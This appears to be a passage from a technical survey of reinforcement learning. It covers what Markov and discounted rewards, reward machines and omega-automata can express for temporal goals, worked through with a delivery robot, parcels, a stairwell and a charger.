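The goal fails the axioms with any constant discount, including 1. The fifth axiom in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses the same γ for all steps. A future with b and a future without it differ in value by 1. Putting a step without b in front of both leaves that difference at 1, so γ must be 1. But if the added step contains b, it reduces the difference to 0, which requires γ to be 0.

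The same method works for never entering the stairwell, with a reward of −1 and a discount of 0 at the first step inside. It does not work for "no delivery before pickup, and eventually a delivery" if a step shows only what the robot is doing now. Without an earlier pickup, a future that consists of one delivery is worth 0, the same as a future in which the robot waits. After a pickup, the delivery is worth 1 and waiting is still worth 0. No discount at the pickup step can turn a gap of 0 into a gap of 1.

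The goal of returning to the charger infinitely often, □◇c, fails for a different reason. The preferences in this framework are over finite histories, and no finite history determines whether □◇c holds. Counting visits without a discount doesn't solve this, because the action with the higher expected count can be the worse one for this goal. Suppose one action leads to the charger forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise traps the robot in a room away from it, while another brings the robot to the charger every tenth step. After n steps, the expected number of visits is about n/2 for the first action and about n/10 for the second, but only the second is certain to satisfy the goal.

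### Attitudes to risk

Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5. Economists represent such risk aversion by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root or a logarithm, to the return before averaging. Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov reward can reproduce this. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions the same way, their returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy

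G₁ = a + b·G₂, with b above 0.

The theorem rules out a reward whose return is the square root of the old return, because that reward would rank all runs in the same order as before. It also rules out the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

The proof again uses discounted visits. When γ is at least 0.5, a sequence of two kinds of step can divide the total discounted weight, 1/(1 − γ), between them in any proportion. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 4. Earning 1 at every step gives the same return as some sequence of 0s and 4s with a quarter of the discounted weight on the 4s. Replacing the rewards with their square roots, 0, 1 and 2, breaks this tie, because the second sequence then has half the return of the first. To preserve all such ties, the gaps between the new rewards must be in the same proportions as the gaps between the old ones.

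Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary. Some condition is needed, because the theorem fails at γ = 0.1. At that value, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank all sequences the same way as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, since the first difference between two sequences always outweighs everything after it. Reinforcement learning rarely uses such small discount factors. The theorem also covers all sequences, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In an environment without loops, a Markov reward can sometimes reproduce a curved utility, but the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the reward may not work elsewhere.

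Risk aversion often requires memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Its objective is the mean total reward minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, but the agent must remember the first reward to do so. Adding that reward to the state solves this problem.

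### What the robot could have done

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. An example is "always be able to return to the charger". A robot can satisfy this without ever going back, as long as it never enters a room from which it cannot reach the charger. LTL cannot express this requirement either, because its formulas describe only the steps of the actual run.

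Skalse and Abate represent a modal task by a reward that may depend on the transition probabilities as well as on the current state and action. In any one environment, the designer can insert the known probabilities and get an ordinary Markov reward. But no single ordinary reward orders policies correctly in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on the probabilities. Suppose the basement has a working lift in one building and a one-way door in another. Entering the basement is harmless in the first and a violation in the second, so the two buildings need different rewards.

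The theorem follows easily from the definitions, as noted in the proof. Its practical importance depends on how often people want such tasks. Skalse and Abate argue that these tasks can make behaviour more robust. A robot trained in an imperfect simulator may underestimate a danger, so it may be safer to penalise states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. They sketch, but have not tested, a learning method in which the agent also estimates how well it could perform a second task, such as returning to the charger, and uses that estimate to compute its reward.

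### Are the axioms reasonable?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, often without noticing. Completeness rules out values that cannot be compared, as some philosophers believe of happiness and justice. It allows someone to judge two options equally good, but not to have no view on how they compare. Independence rules out some common attitudes to risk. The paper recommends considering other ways to describe goals alongside reward, rather than abandoning reward.

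Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reply by taking the objection further. They accept the five-axiom theorem but argue that living things violate two of the axioms, completeness and independence. Against completeness, they argue that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, with no common scale on which to rank them. This is a weak argument about goals, because the axiom is about the options one designer or agent compares, not how species rank against each other. Their case against independence is stronger. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk below a lethal limit has a constraint as well as a quantity to maximise. Mixing in a safe option can bring a risky strategy within the limit and so reverse a preference.

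Shakerinava and colleagues question continuity instead. Continuity fails if any chance of a catastrophe is worse than every safe option, because then no mixture of the catastrophe and a good outcome is exactly as good as a mediocre safe one. They prove that representing such preferences requires more than one number per step.

None of these objections applies to a temporal goal if the designer cares only about its probability of success. Any two such probabilities can be compared, and each is the expected value of a score that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first four axioms therefore hold whenever a finite history settles the outcome. In the pickup example, only the fifth axiom fails, and the designer can fix this by including in the state whether the robot has already picked up the parcel.

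## What a reward with memory adds

If the state includes whether the robot has already picked up the parcel, a delivery after the pickup can earn a different reward from one before it. A reward machine systematically adds facts like this to the state. With reward machines, discounted rewards can express every safety and co-safety goal that a finite automaton can check. They still cannot express "return to the charger infinitely often", because the obstacle to expressing that goal is not a lack of memory.

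### Building a reward machine

A reward machine has three parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀;
- a transition function δ, where δ(u, σ) is the next machine state after the machine reads the set of labels σ in state u;
- a reward function ρ, where ρ(u, σ) is the reward for that step.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a simple reward machine. In the paper's general version, each machine state supplies a Markov reward function, so the reward can also depend on the environment's states and actions. A machine may have terminal states, which end the episode, or it may run forever.

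Suppose the goal is "pick up the parcel, then deliver it, and never enter the stairwell". The labels are k for a pickup, d for a delivery and s for the stairwell. Two histories need different machine states if the same future should earn different rewards after them:

1. A delivery earns 1 after a pickup and nothing before it, so the machine needs the states "start" and "carrying".
2. Only the first such delivery counts, so it needs a third state, "delivered".
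3. Entering the stairwell costs 1, and nothing the robot does later can repair the violation. This requires a fourth state, "failed".

The table gives the next state and reward for each case, assuming a pickup and a delivery never happen in the same step. If s is true, the first column applies whatever else is true.

| Machine state | s | k | d | none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | failed, −1 | carrying, 0 | start, 0 | start, 0 |
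| carrying | failed, −1 | carrying, 0 | delivered, 1 | carrying, 0 |
| delivered | failed, −1 | delivered, 0 | delivered, 0 | delivered, 0 |
| failed | failed, 0 | failed, 0 | failed, 0 | failed, 0 |

If the robot picks up the parcel at step 2, delivers it at step 5 and enters the stairwell at step 8, its return at γ = 0.9 is 0.9⁵ − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.16.

The "delivered" state is not terminal, because the robot must still stay out of the stairwell after the delivery. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent brings coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Their machine stops when the coffee arrives, so the ban on stepping on decorations applies only until then. Their goal is therefore a co-safety property, whereas a rule that must never be broken requires a machine that keeps running.

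### The product MDP

In the original environment, the reward for a delivery is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, depending on the past. The product MDP removes this dependence by pairing each environment state x with a machine state u. If the robot takes action a in the pair (x, u), then:

- it earns ρ(u, L(x)), where L(x) is the set of labels true in x;
- it moves to (x′, δ(u, L(x))) with probability P(x, a, x′).

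Both lines depend only on the current pair and the action, so the reward and the transitions are Markov. A delivery always earns 1 in the pair (desk, carrying) and 0 in (desk, start). Toro Icarte and colleagues attach labels to transitions instead of states, which changes the timing by one step but not the argument.

A policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached, so any standard learning algorithm can work on the product. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) notes that some positional policy on the product is optimal. In the original environment, this policy needs only finite memory, because the robot only has to track the machine state.

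The product also distinguishes the two coin-tossing robots in the hallway, which have equal returns under every Markov reward. A machine can store the lane of the first trip and give −1 the first time the robot changes lane. The robot that tosses once then has a return of 0, while the robot that tosses before every trip has an expected return of −0.45/0.55 ≈ −0.82 at γ = 0.9.

This works only if the agent can see the machine state. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) tested this on a grid where an agent had to visit letters in a fixed order. Moving to C was correct only after the agent had visited B. Agents that saw the machine state learned the task within 1,000 episodes, but an agent that received only the rewards did not learn it reliably.

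### The cost in states

The product has up to |S| × |U| states. With 500 positions in the building, the four-state machine gives at most 2,000 product states. Some goals need much larger machines. If the robot must visit ten desks in any order, the machine has to store which desks the robot has visited. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states, so the product has up to 512,000 states.

Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the extra learning time with a method called counterfactual experiences. After each real step, the learner also computes the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced from every other machine state. Suppose the robot passes a desk before it has the parcel. The learner can use this step to learn how to reach the desk with the parcel, because the movement is the same either way. Each real step then provides |U| updates, one for each machine state, and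 the method still converges to an optimal policy with tabular Q-learning.

Another approach splits the task into separately learned subtasks, one for each change of machine state. It can learn quickly but may settle on a worse policy. In the coffee example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

### Compiling a goal into a machine

For a safety or co-safety goal, an owner does not have to invent the machine by hand:

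1. Take the prefixes that prove success, for a co-safety goal, or violation, for a safety goal.
2. If these prefixes form a regular language, build a deterministic finite automaton that recognises them. It enters a goal state or a trap state at the first such prefix and never leaves.
3. Turn the automaton into a reward machine by giving 1 on entering the goal state or −1 on entering the trap state. All other rewards are 0.

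For h U d, "hold the parcel until delivery", the automaton has the states "holding", "delivered" and "dropped". The machine gives a reward of 1 on the move from "holding" to "delivered". Giving 1 at every step from the delivery onwards would multiply every return by 1/(1 − γ), so the order of the runs would stay the same.

The parcel-and-stairwell machine has both a reward and a penalty because its goal combines a co-safety goal with a safety goal. The combined goal is an obligation property, so no bounded reward can make the runs that satisfy it exactly the best ones. In the machine's best runs, the agent picks up the parcel at step 0, delivers it at step 1 and never enters the stairwell. If the agent delivers the parcel later and still avoids the stairwell, the run also satisfies the goal but has a lower return.

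Donnelly and colleagues start from a monitor with four verdicts on the run so far: "true", "currently true", "currently false" and "false". Verdicts of "true" and "false" are final, while the other two can still change. Their machine ends the episode in failure on "false" and in success on "true" or "currently true". This suits tasks that end, but a prohibition on its own would be "currently true" from the first safe step, so the episode would end in success before the robot had done anything.

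Language models can now write many of these machines from a description in English. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) gave a model 12 tasks, including "always avoid triangles" and visiting objects in a repeating order. The model had to choose the labels and then write the machine. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine behaved exactly like an expert's. When the model received the expert's labels, all 120 machines were correct.

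Detecting the labels was harder, and a machine that encodes the goal perfectly can still give the wrong rewards if its labels are wrong. In a separate experiment with expert-written machines, the same model detected the labels from images of the scene. The trained robot succeeded at closing and locking a drawer and a window 53% of the time with these labels, compared with 97% with the true labels.

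### Memory and the discounted sum

Two separate things limit what a reward machine can express. Its memory determines which prefixes can trigger a reward, and the discounted sum determines how an endless sequence of rewards becomes a score. More memory relaxes only the first limit:

| Memory | Prefixes that can trigger a reward | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| one state | those whose last step has certain labels | never enter the stairwell |
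| finitely many states | any regular language | pick up the parcel, then deliver it |
| a stack | any deterministic context-free language | find the parcel, then retrace the route |
| the whole history | any set of prefixes | deliver at a step whose number is prime |

Each example is a safety or co-safety goal. A recurrence goal such as □◇c does not fit in any row, because with bounded rewards the discounted return stays continuous however much memory the machine has. A one-state machine can detect every visit to the charger, but it cannot score the visits so that the return depends only on whether they repeat forever.

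This is easy to miss in an experiment. In Parac and Ardon's looping task, for example, the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle repeatedly, and it completed as many rounds per episode as an agent trained with the true labels. But the episodes were finite, so the result cannot show whether a discounted reward favours agents that continue forever.

### Stacks, stored numbers and noise

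Several recent extensions change the machine and keep the discounted sum. One adds a stack, the first row of the table beyond what finite machines can do. A stack is a memory of unlimited depth where the machine can read only the top symbol. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses one for an agent that must find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. The machine adds each outward move to the stack and removes it when the agent makes the opposite move on the way back.

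A finite machine cannot do this for routes of every length, because each outward route requires a different return and so needs its own machine state. The stack can hold about 1.5 trillion different sequences of up to 20 moves in four directions. An agent that sees the whole stack must learn what to do for each sequence it meets. However, the top symbol alone determines the next move back, and it has only five possible values, including one for an empty stack.

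The experiments reflect this difference. An agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, while one that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. Varricchione and colleagues also tested machines with counters, which store the route as one large number. Of the two agents that used these machines, one solved the smallest maze and the other solved none, partly because updating the number took so long that episodes reached their time limit. In a simpler counting task, the best counter-based agent did about as well as the best stack-based one.

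In the larger of two continuous environments, a stack-based agent succeeded consistently, but a neural network with its own learned memory did not. The stack-based agent had an advantage because it was given the relevant part of the history, whereas the network had to learn what to remember.

Donnelly and colleagues add stored numbers instead. Their machines use the Runtime Monitoring Language, a language built for checking programs as they run. The machine's state is the part of the specification that remains to be satisfied, and each event rewrites it. Such a machine can express "read a number N, then make N deliveries" for every N. A finite machine would need a separate set of states for each N. The product may then be infinite, and ordinary tabular learning is no longer guaranteed to converge.

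In their main experiment, the agent had to read a number from 1 to 10, visit B and C, and then visit D that many times. It learned the task for every number. Rival machines with counters failed above 3, but only because the experimenters had defined their input events up to 3. Even a finite reward machine can handle numbers up to 10, so the result shows only that stored variables make such goals easier to write.

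The same applies to the maze. If every episode has at most n steps, a large enough finite machine can store every possible history. Adding a stack or a stored number makes the machine more compact, but it lets the reward express new goals only when episodes can be arbitrarily long.

Stochastic reward machines can express the same temporal goals as ordinary reward machines. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) let each transition draw its reward from a probability distribution, for example because the price of delivered ore varies. They prove that two machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies. Replacing each distribution with its mean therefore gives an ordinary reward machine for the same goal.

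Corazza and colleagues' extension helps when the agent doesn't know the machine and must infer it from noisy rewards. An algorithm for ordinary reward machines treats each random difference in reward as a sign of hidden memory, so it keeps adding states. Their algorithm instead looks for the smallest machine that explains the rewards to within a known noise bound. It found optimal policies in a mining task and a farming task, while the ordinary algorithm timed out on both. Without noise, the two algorithms performed equally well.

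Symbolic reward machines, from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), replace the labels with formulas about the environment's state. An owner can write "battery below 20%" on a transition without first defining a label for it. The machine still has a finite set of states, so its memory remains finite.

### Reward machines and omega-automata

Reward machines can express some requirements over infinite sequences. For example, the best runs of the one-state machine with the stairwell penalty are exactly those that satisfy □¬s. Researchers often describe reward machines as less expressive than omega-automata. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* attributes this to an inability to express requirements over infinite sequences, which is too broad.

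The finite-state part of the two devices is the same. Both read labels and move between finitely many states, and they differ in how they score an infinite run. Chatterjee and colleagues make the comparison directly by taking a finite machine with a number on each transition and scoring its runs in several ways. Suppose the number is 1 for each step at the charger and 0 for every other step:

| Steps at the charger | Largest number that occurs infinitely often | Smallest number that occurs infinitely often | Discounted return at γ = 0.9 |
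|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 only | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| every tenth step, starting at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.54 |
| every step from 20 onwards | 1 | 1 | 1.22 |

The first score is 1 exactly when the run satisfies □◇c, so it works like a Büchi automaton, and the second is 1 exactly when the run satisfies the persistence goal ◇□c. Neither needs more memory than the discounted return, which here ranks the three runs in the opposite order. With a Rabin condition as the score, deterministic finite machines can express every omega-regular goal.

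Whether the common claim is true therefore depends on how a goal is defined. Discounted reward machines are strictly weaker if a goal must be the set of best runs, but if a goal can be a threshold on the return, each formalism can express goals that the other can't. If the score is the long-run average reward, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an optimality-preserving translation of every omega-regular goal into reward machines.

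*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* combines the two kinds of score in one machine. Some transitions are accepting, as in a Büchi automaton, and all transitions can carry rewards. The agent first maximises its probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it then maximises the discounted return.

In the example, a robot patrols four rooms, and a dangling wire lies across the shortest circuit. The robot can take a longer route or try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. With a discounted reward for each completed round, fixing the wire is better because every later round is shorter. If one machine state is made accepting, so that endless patrolling takes priority, the longer route is better. A Q-learning agent learned this safe route on a product with 876 states.

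With this combination, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step away from the charger but must visit the charger infinitely often. The longer it stays away before it begins regular visits, the closer its discounted return gets to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), but it violates the goal if it never goes back.

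## Why chance breaks the match, even for prohibitions

A reward of −1 at the first step in the stairwell and 0 at every other step gives the highest return to exactly the runs that satisfy □¬s. But when outcomes are random, maximising expected return can lead the robot to choose a policy that is certain to enter the stairwell eventually over one that would stay out forever with probability 0.9. This happens because the same policy can produce different runs, and its expected discounted return depends on when the robot enters the stairwell as well as on how likely it is to enter.

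### A small risk now or certain failure later

Let T be the step of the first violation, with T = ∞ if there is none. A violating run has a return of −γ^T and a satisfying run has a return of 0. To maximise the expected return, the robot must therefore minimise

E[γ^T] = Pr(T = 0) + γ·Pr(T = 1) + γ²·Pr(T = 2) + …

The probability of violation is the same sum without the powers of γ. The two sums can rank policies differently because the discounted sum gives hardly any weight to a late violation, which the probability counts in full.

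Suppose the robot starts in a hallway beside the stairs and has two policies:

- Policy A crosses the landing to a storeroom far from any stairs. The robot slips into the stairwell at step 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise never enters it.
- Policy B stays in the hallway. From step 1 onwards, the robot slips into the stairwell with probability 0.01 at each step.

With γ = 0.9, policy A has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For policy B, the cost is

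0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99² × 0.01 × 0.9³ + … = 0.009/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 0.083.

Policy B has the lower expected discounted penalty, so the robot stays in the hallway. It has a 63% chance of entering the stairwell within 100 steps and a more than 99.99% chance within 1,000. It eventually enters with probability 1, whereas policy A avoids the stairwell forever with probability 0.9. Raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 would not change the robot's choice, because it would multiply the expected discounted penalty of both policies by 1,000.

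A Markov reward that penalizes every bad step, not just the first, causes a further problem. Littman and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two routes. One route passes through a bad state for a single step. The other avoids all bad states with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in one forever. The user wants the agent to reach the goal without touching a bad state, so the second route is better for any p below 1. Littman and colleagues set γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of r for each bad step. At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 gives the right choice. At p = 0.3, no value of r does, because the total discounted penalty for being stuck forever is 5r, so the second route's expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 times the first's. A reward machine that penalizes only the first bad step fixes this example, and any r above about 0.34 then works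 at p = 0.3. But it does not fix the choice between policies A and B, where the penalty already applies only once.

### A run that may end at any step

If the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the robot does, it lasts until at least step t with probability γ^t. E[γ^T] is therefore the probability that a violation occurs before the run ends. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove this for safety in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reaching a target.

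At γ = 0.9, the imagined run ends at step 9 on average. Under policy B, the first violation comes at step 100 on average, and only about one imagined run in 38,000 lasts that long. The robot is therefore correctly solving a different safety problem, that of staying safe over such short runs, where the hallway is slightly safer than the landing.

Li and colleagues also give an equation for the probability V of staying safe until the end of the imagined run. An unsafe state has V = 0. For a safe state,

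V = (1 − γ) + γ · (the expected V of the next state).

The storeroom leads only to itself, so V = 0.1 + 0.9 × V, which gives V = 1. From the start, policy A has V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.91. Policy B satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V, so V ≈ 0.917. These two values are 1 minus the corresponding costs.

An obvious remedy is to remove the discount. With γ = 1, a single penalty of 1 gives an expected return of exactly minus the probability of violation. According to *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Camacho and colleagues showed that both safety and co-safety goals translate into reward machines when there is no discount. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns separate estimates for reward and for rule violations. The paper recommends γ = 1 for the violations whenever episodes are sure to end, because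 a discount would make distant but inevitable violations look less serious, as it does with policy B.

On endless runs, removing the discount causes a problem for the learning algorithm. At γ = 1, the equation for the storeroom becomes V = V, which any number satisfies. Many algorithms learn by repeatedly applying such equations to their current estimates. With γ below 1, each application brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so the estimates converge to a single solution. Li and colleagues introduce their discount for this reason and present the discounted value as a surrogate for the probability of staying safe forever.

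### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Another remedy is to keep a discount but choose γ closer to 1. If policy B has a risk of ε per step, its cost is

ε·γ / (1 − (1 − ε)·γ),

while policy A still costs 0.1·γ. Setting the two equal shows that policy B has the lower cost whenever

γ < (1 − 10ε)/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.9/0.99 = 10/11, or about 0.909. Above it, the robot correctly chooses policy A. But as policy B's risk per step shrinks, the limit moves towards 1:

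| Policy B's risk per step | Average step of B's first violation | B has the lower cost for γ below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9910 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.99910 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.999991 |

In every row, policy B eventually enters the stairwell with probability 1. The robot avoids policy B only if the gap between γ and 1 is smaller than about nine times the risk per step. So whatever γ the owner chooses, the robot will choose policy B if the risk is small enough.

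For one known, finite environment, some γ below 1 is always high enough. As γ approaches 1, E[γ^T] approaches the probability that T is finite, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows for reaching a state. The environment and the reward machine together have only finitely many deterministic positional policies. The expected return of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so any two policies can swap ranks only finitely many times. Above the last swap, the same policies stay optimal as γ approaches 1, so they have the lowest probability of violation. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls the value of γ at the last swap the Blackwell discount factor and proves that every finite MDP has one.

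The required γ can be extremely close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) report examples in which 1/(1 − γ) has to grow like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. Ignoring constant factors, 60 states can then require a γ within about a millionth of 1. They also derive upper limits, but only for whole-number rewards and transition probabilities that are fractions with a known common denominator. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, as the table shows by changing only one transition probability from row to row.

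A fixed time limit removes this dependence. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a constraint meant to keep the probability of any violation during steps 0 to H at or below δ. If the constraint discounts later steps, that probability can rise to at most δ·κ, where κ is the average of γ^(−k) for k from 0 to H. With H = 100 and δ = 5%, the bound is 5.3% at γ = 0.999 and 8.6% at γ = 0.99, whatever the transition probabilities are. At γ = 0.9 it exceeds 100%. For any fixed γ below 1, κ grows without limit as H increases, so the bound gives no guarantee for "never".

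### No discounted reward avoids the problem

Perhaps the owner has simply chosen a bad reward, and a cleverer one would work for every slip probability. Alur and colleagues prove that this is impossible. They show it first for reachability goals such as ◇d, with an environment of four states. In the version here, the robot has to deliver a parcel upstairs and can choose between a steep ramp and a lift:

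- s0 is the start, the only state where the robot has a choice.
- s1 is the desk, where the label d is true. The robot stays there.
- s2 is the queue for the lift. At each step the robot remains in the queue with probability p3, and otherwise the lift takes it to the desk.
- s3 is the bottom of the ramp, where the robot lies overturned forever.

The ramp action leads to the desk with probability p1 and otherwise to s3. The lift action leads to the queue with probability p2, which is 1 throughout the proof. These two actions give two deterministic policies, "ramp" and "lift".

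Suppose that some discounted reward selects only policies that are best for ◇d, for every choice of the three probabilities. The owner has to fix this reward before learning the probabilities, as an optimality-preserving translation requires. The rewards can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any policies. The proof then derives a contradiction:

1. Set all three probabilities to 1. The ramp now always works and the lift never comes, so only "ramp" satisfies the goal. Let G₁ be the return of the run up the ramp and G₂ the return of waiting forever. G₁ must exceed G₂ by some ε > 0.
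2. Choose t so large that all rewards after the first t steps are worth at most ε/2, which means γ^t/(1 − γ) ≤ ε/2. Any run that waits in the queue for t steps then has a return of at most G₂ + ε/2, whatever happens later. This is at most G₁ − ε/2.
3. Now let the lift come, but very rarely. Choose p3 below 1 but so close to it that the chance of the lift coming within t steps is at most (ε/8)·(1 − γ). No run has a return above 1/(1 − γ), so these early arrivals add at most ε/8 to the expected return. The expected return of "lift" is therefore at most G₁ − 3ε/8.
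4. Make the ramp slightly unreliable. Choose p1 below 1 but close enough to it that p1·G₁ is at least G₁ − ε/4. The expected return of "ramp" is then at least G₁ − ε/4, which is higher than that of "lift".

In this final environment, the robot takes the ramp and delivers with probability p1 < 1. With the lift, it would have delivered with probability 1, because a lift with any fixed chance of coming at each step comes eventually. So the reward selects the wrong policy, which contradicts the assumption.

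The proof works because the reward has to distinguish a lift that never comes from a ramp that always works. This fixes the margin ε between their values, but a lift that comes rarely enough has almost the same value as one that never comes. The result holds even if each reward depends on every state and action so far.

The mistake guaranteed by the theorem may be small, since p1 may have to be very close to 1. But with a simple reward of 1 for the first delivery, the mistake can be large. If γ = 0.9 and the lift comes with probability 0.01 at each step, "lift" has an expected return of about 0.074. A ramp that works only one time in ten has an expected return of 0.09, so the reward favors the ramp even though the lift eventually comes with probability 1.

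Alur and colleagues remark that the proof is easy to modify for safety. One way is to keep the four states but make s1 the stairwell, s2 the hallway and s3 the storeroom, with the goal of never reaching s1. When all the probabilities are 1, crossing the landing always ends in the stairwell and staying in the hallway is safe, so the reward must give the hallway a higher return by some ε > 0. If each step in the hallway instead has a small enough chance of leading to the stairwell, and the landing has a small enough chance of leading to the storeroom, the hallway keeps its higher expected return. But staying in the hallway now eventually leads to the stairwell with probability 1, while crossing the landing has some chance of avoiding it.

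### Why the rewards must be bounded

Step 2 of the proof relies on the rewards after step t adding little to the discounted return. This is true if all rewards lie between two fixed numbers, as they do for every finite reward machine. Without such a limit, the theorem is false, because the ever-growing rewards that cancel the discount for ◇b can also be used as penalties, which makes the expected return exactly minus the probability of violation. No finite reward machine can implement these penalties.

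Letting the discount factor vary between states does not help if every factor is below 1. A finite environment has a largest factor, and later rewards shrink at least as fast as its powers, so the same proof works. Alur and colleagues also show how to turn varying discounts into a single one, by adding a state where the run effectively ends and making the robot jump there more often from states with a lower factor. The theorem does not apply to the varying discount that Bowling and colleagues allow, because that discount can equal exactly 1 until the first violation.

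### When certain safety is possible

The penalty does work for every γ between 0 and 1 if some policy avoids violation with probability 1. Such a policy has an expected discounted penalty of 0, and any policy that might enter the stairwell has a larger one, however late the violation would come.

If the storeroom had a second door that the robot could reach without crossing the landing, using that door would cost 0 and beat policy B even at γ = 0.1. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) use the same fact for systems without chance, where a controller's discounted risk is γ raised to the time of failure, or 0 if it never fails. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) allow policies that choose actions at random and note that the condition does not depend on γ. The argument above also needs no restriction on the transitions.

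This guarantee no longer holds if even the safest policy carries some risk. Suppose policy A's risk at the landing falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and policy B's risk per step falls to 0.00005. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted loss is 0.0009 for policy A and about 0.00045 for policy B. The robot again chooses the policy that is certain to fail eventually, although the alternative is safe forever with probability 0.999. Physical robots rarely have a policy with zero risk, so in practice the guarantee mostly applies to simplified models in which the designer has ruled some events out.

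### Why "eventually" has no such guarantee

Reachability goals lack even this guarantee, as the risky shortcut to the desk showed. Even a much worse gamble can have a higher expected return than a certain delivery. At γ = 0.9, a certain delivery at step 10 has a return of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, while a gamble that delivers at step 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never, has an expected return of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

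Raising γ above about 0.926 corrects this choice, but as with the shortcut, the limit depends on the environment.

The example needs chance. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy either delivers at some step n, for a return of γ^n, or never delivers, for a return of 0. Any delivery is better than none, so an optimal policy delivers if it can, and discounting only makes it choose the fastest way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves this for every discount factor, with the added condition that the system must reach its target before entering a failure state.

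The discount lowers the return for satisfying "eventually" but not for satisfying "never". A robot satisfies □¬s by having no violation at any step, so there is no event to discount, and every satisfying run has the highest possible return, 0. A robot satisfies ◇d at a particular step, and the discount reduces the value of that success more the later it comes. A very late delivery has nearly the same return as no delivery, so even a robot that is certain to deliver can have a low score.

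Both goals use the same quantity, E[γ^T], where T is here the first step at which some event b happens. For every γ, it equals 0 exactly when b has probability 0. Policies that give b probability 0 are the best ones for "never b" and the worst ones for "eventually b". We can therefore always use a discounted reward to determine whether a delivery is possible, but not always to find a policy that makes it certain.

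Designers sometimes penalize the robot for each step until the delivery instead of rewarding the delivery. With a penalty of 1 per step, the return is −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which ranks all policies in the same order as before. At γ = 0.9, the expected return is −5.5 for the gamble and about −6.5 for the certain delivery.

No other bounded discounted reward can provide the missing guarantee either. In the final environment of Alur and colleagues' proof, taking the lift delivers the parcel with probability 1, yet taking the ramp is still optimal under the reward. In the safety version, by contrast, every policy must have some chance of ending in the stairwell, because any policy certain to avoid it would be optimal under the ordinary penalty.

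## Turning "infinitely often" into reward with an automaton and a discount near one

No bounded discounted reward makes the best runs exactly those that satisfy □◇c, which means returning to the charger infinitely often. Researchers can still train agents on such goals by combining the environment with a Büchi automaton, attaching rewards to the accepting states and changing how the discount works. In any finite environment, this finds the right policy if a parameter is close enough to 1, but how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

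The obvious method keeps the ordinary discount and gives a reward of 1 at every accepting state. For □◇c, this means a reward of 1 per charger visit. At γ = 0.9, a robot that visits the charger every tenth step forever gets only 1.54, while one that spends steps 0 to 4 there and never returns gets 4.10, even though it violates □◇c. Raising γ corrects this, with the first robot starting to get more than the second somewhere between γ = 0.975 and γ = 0.98.

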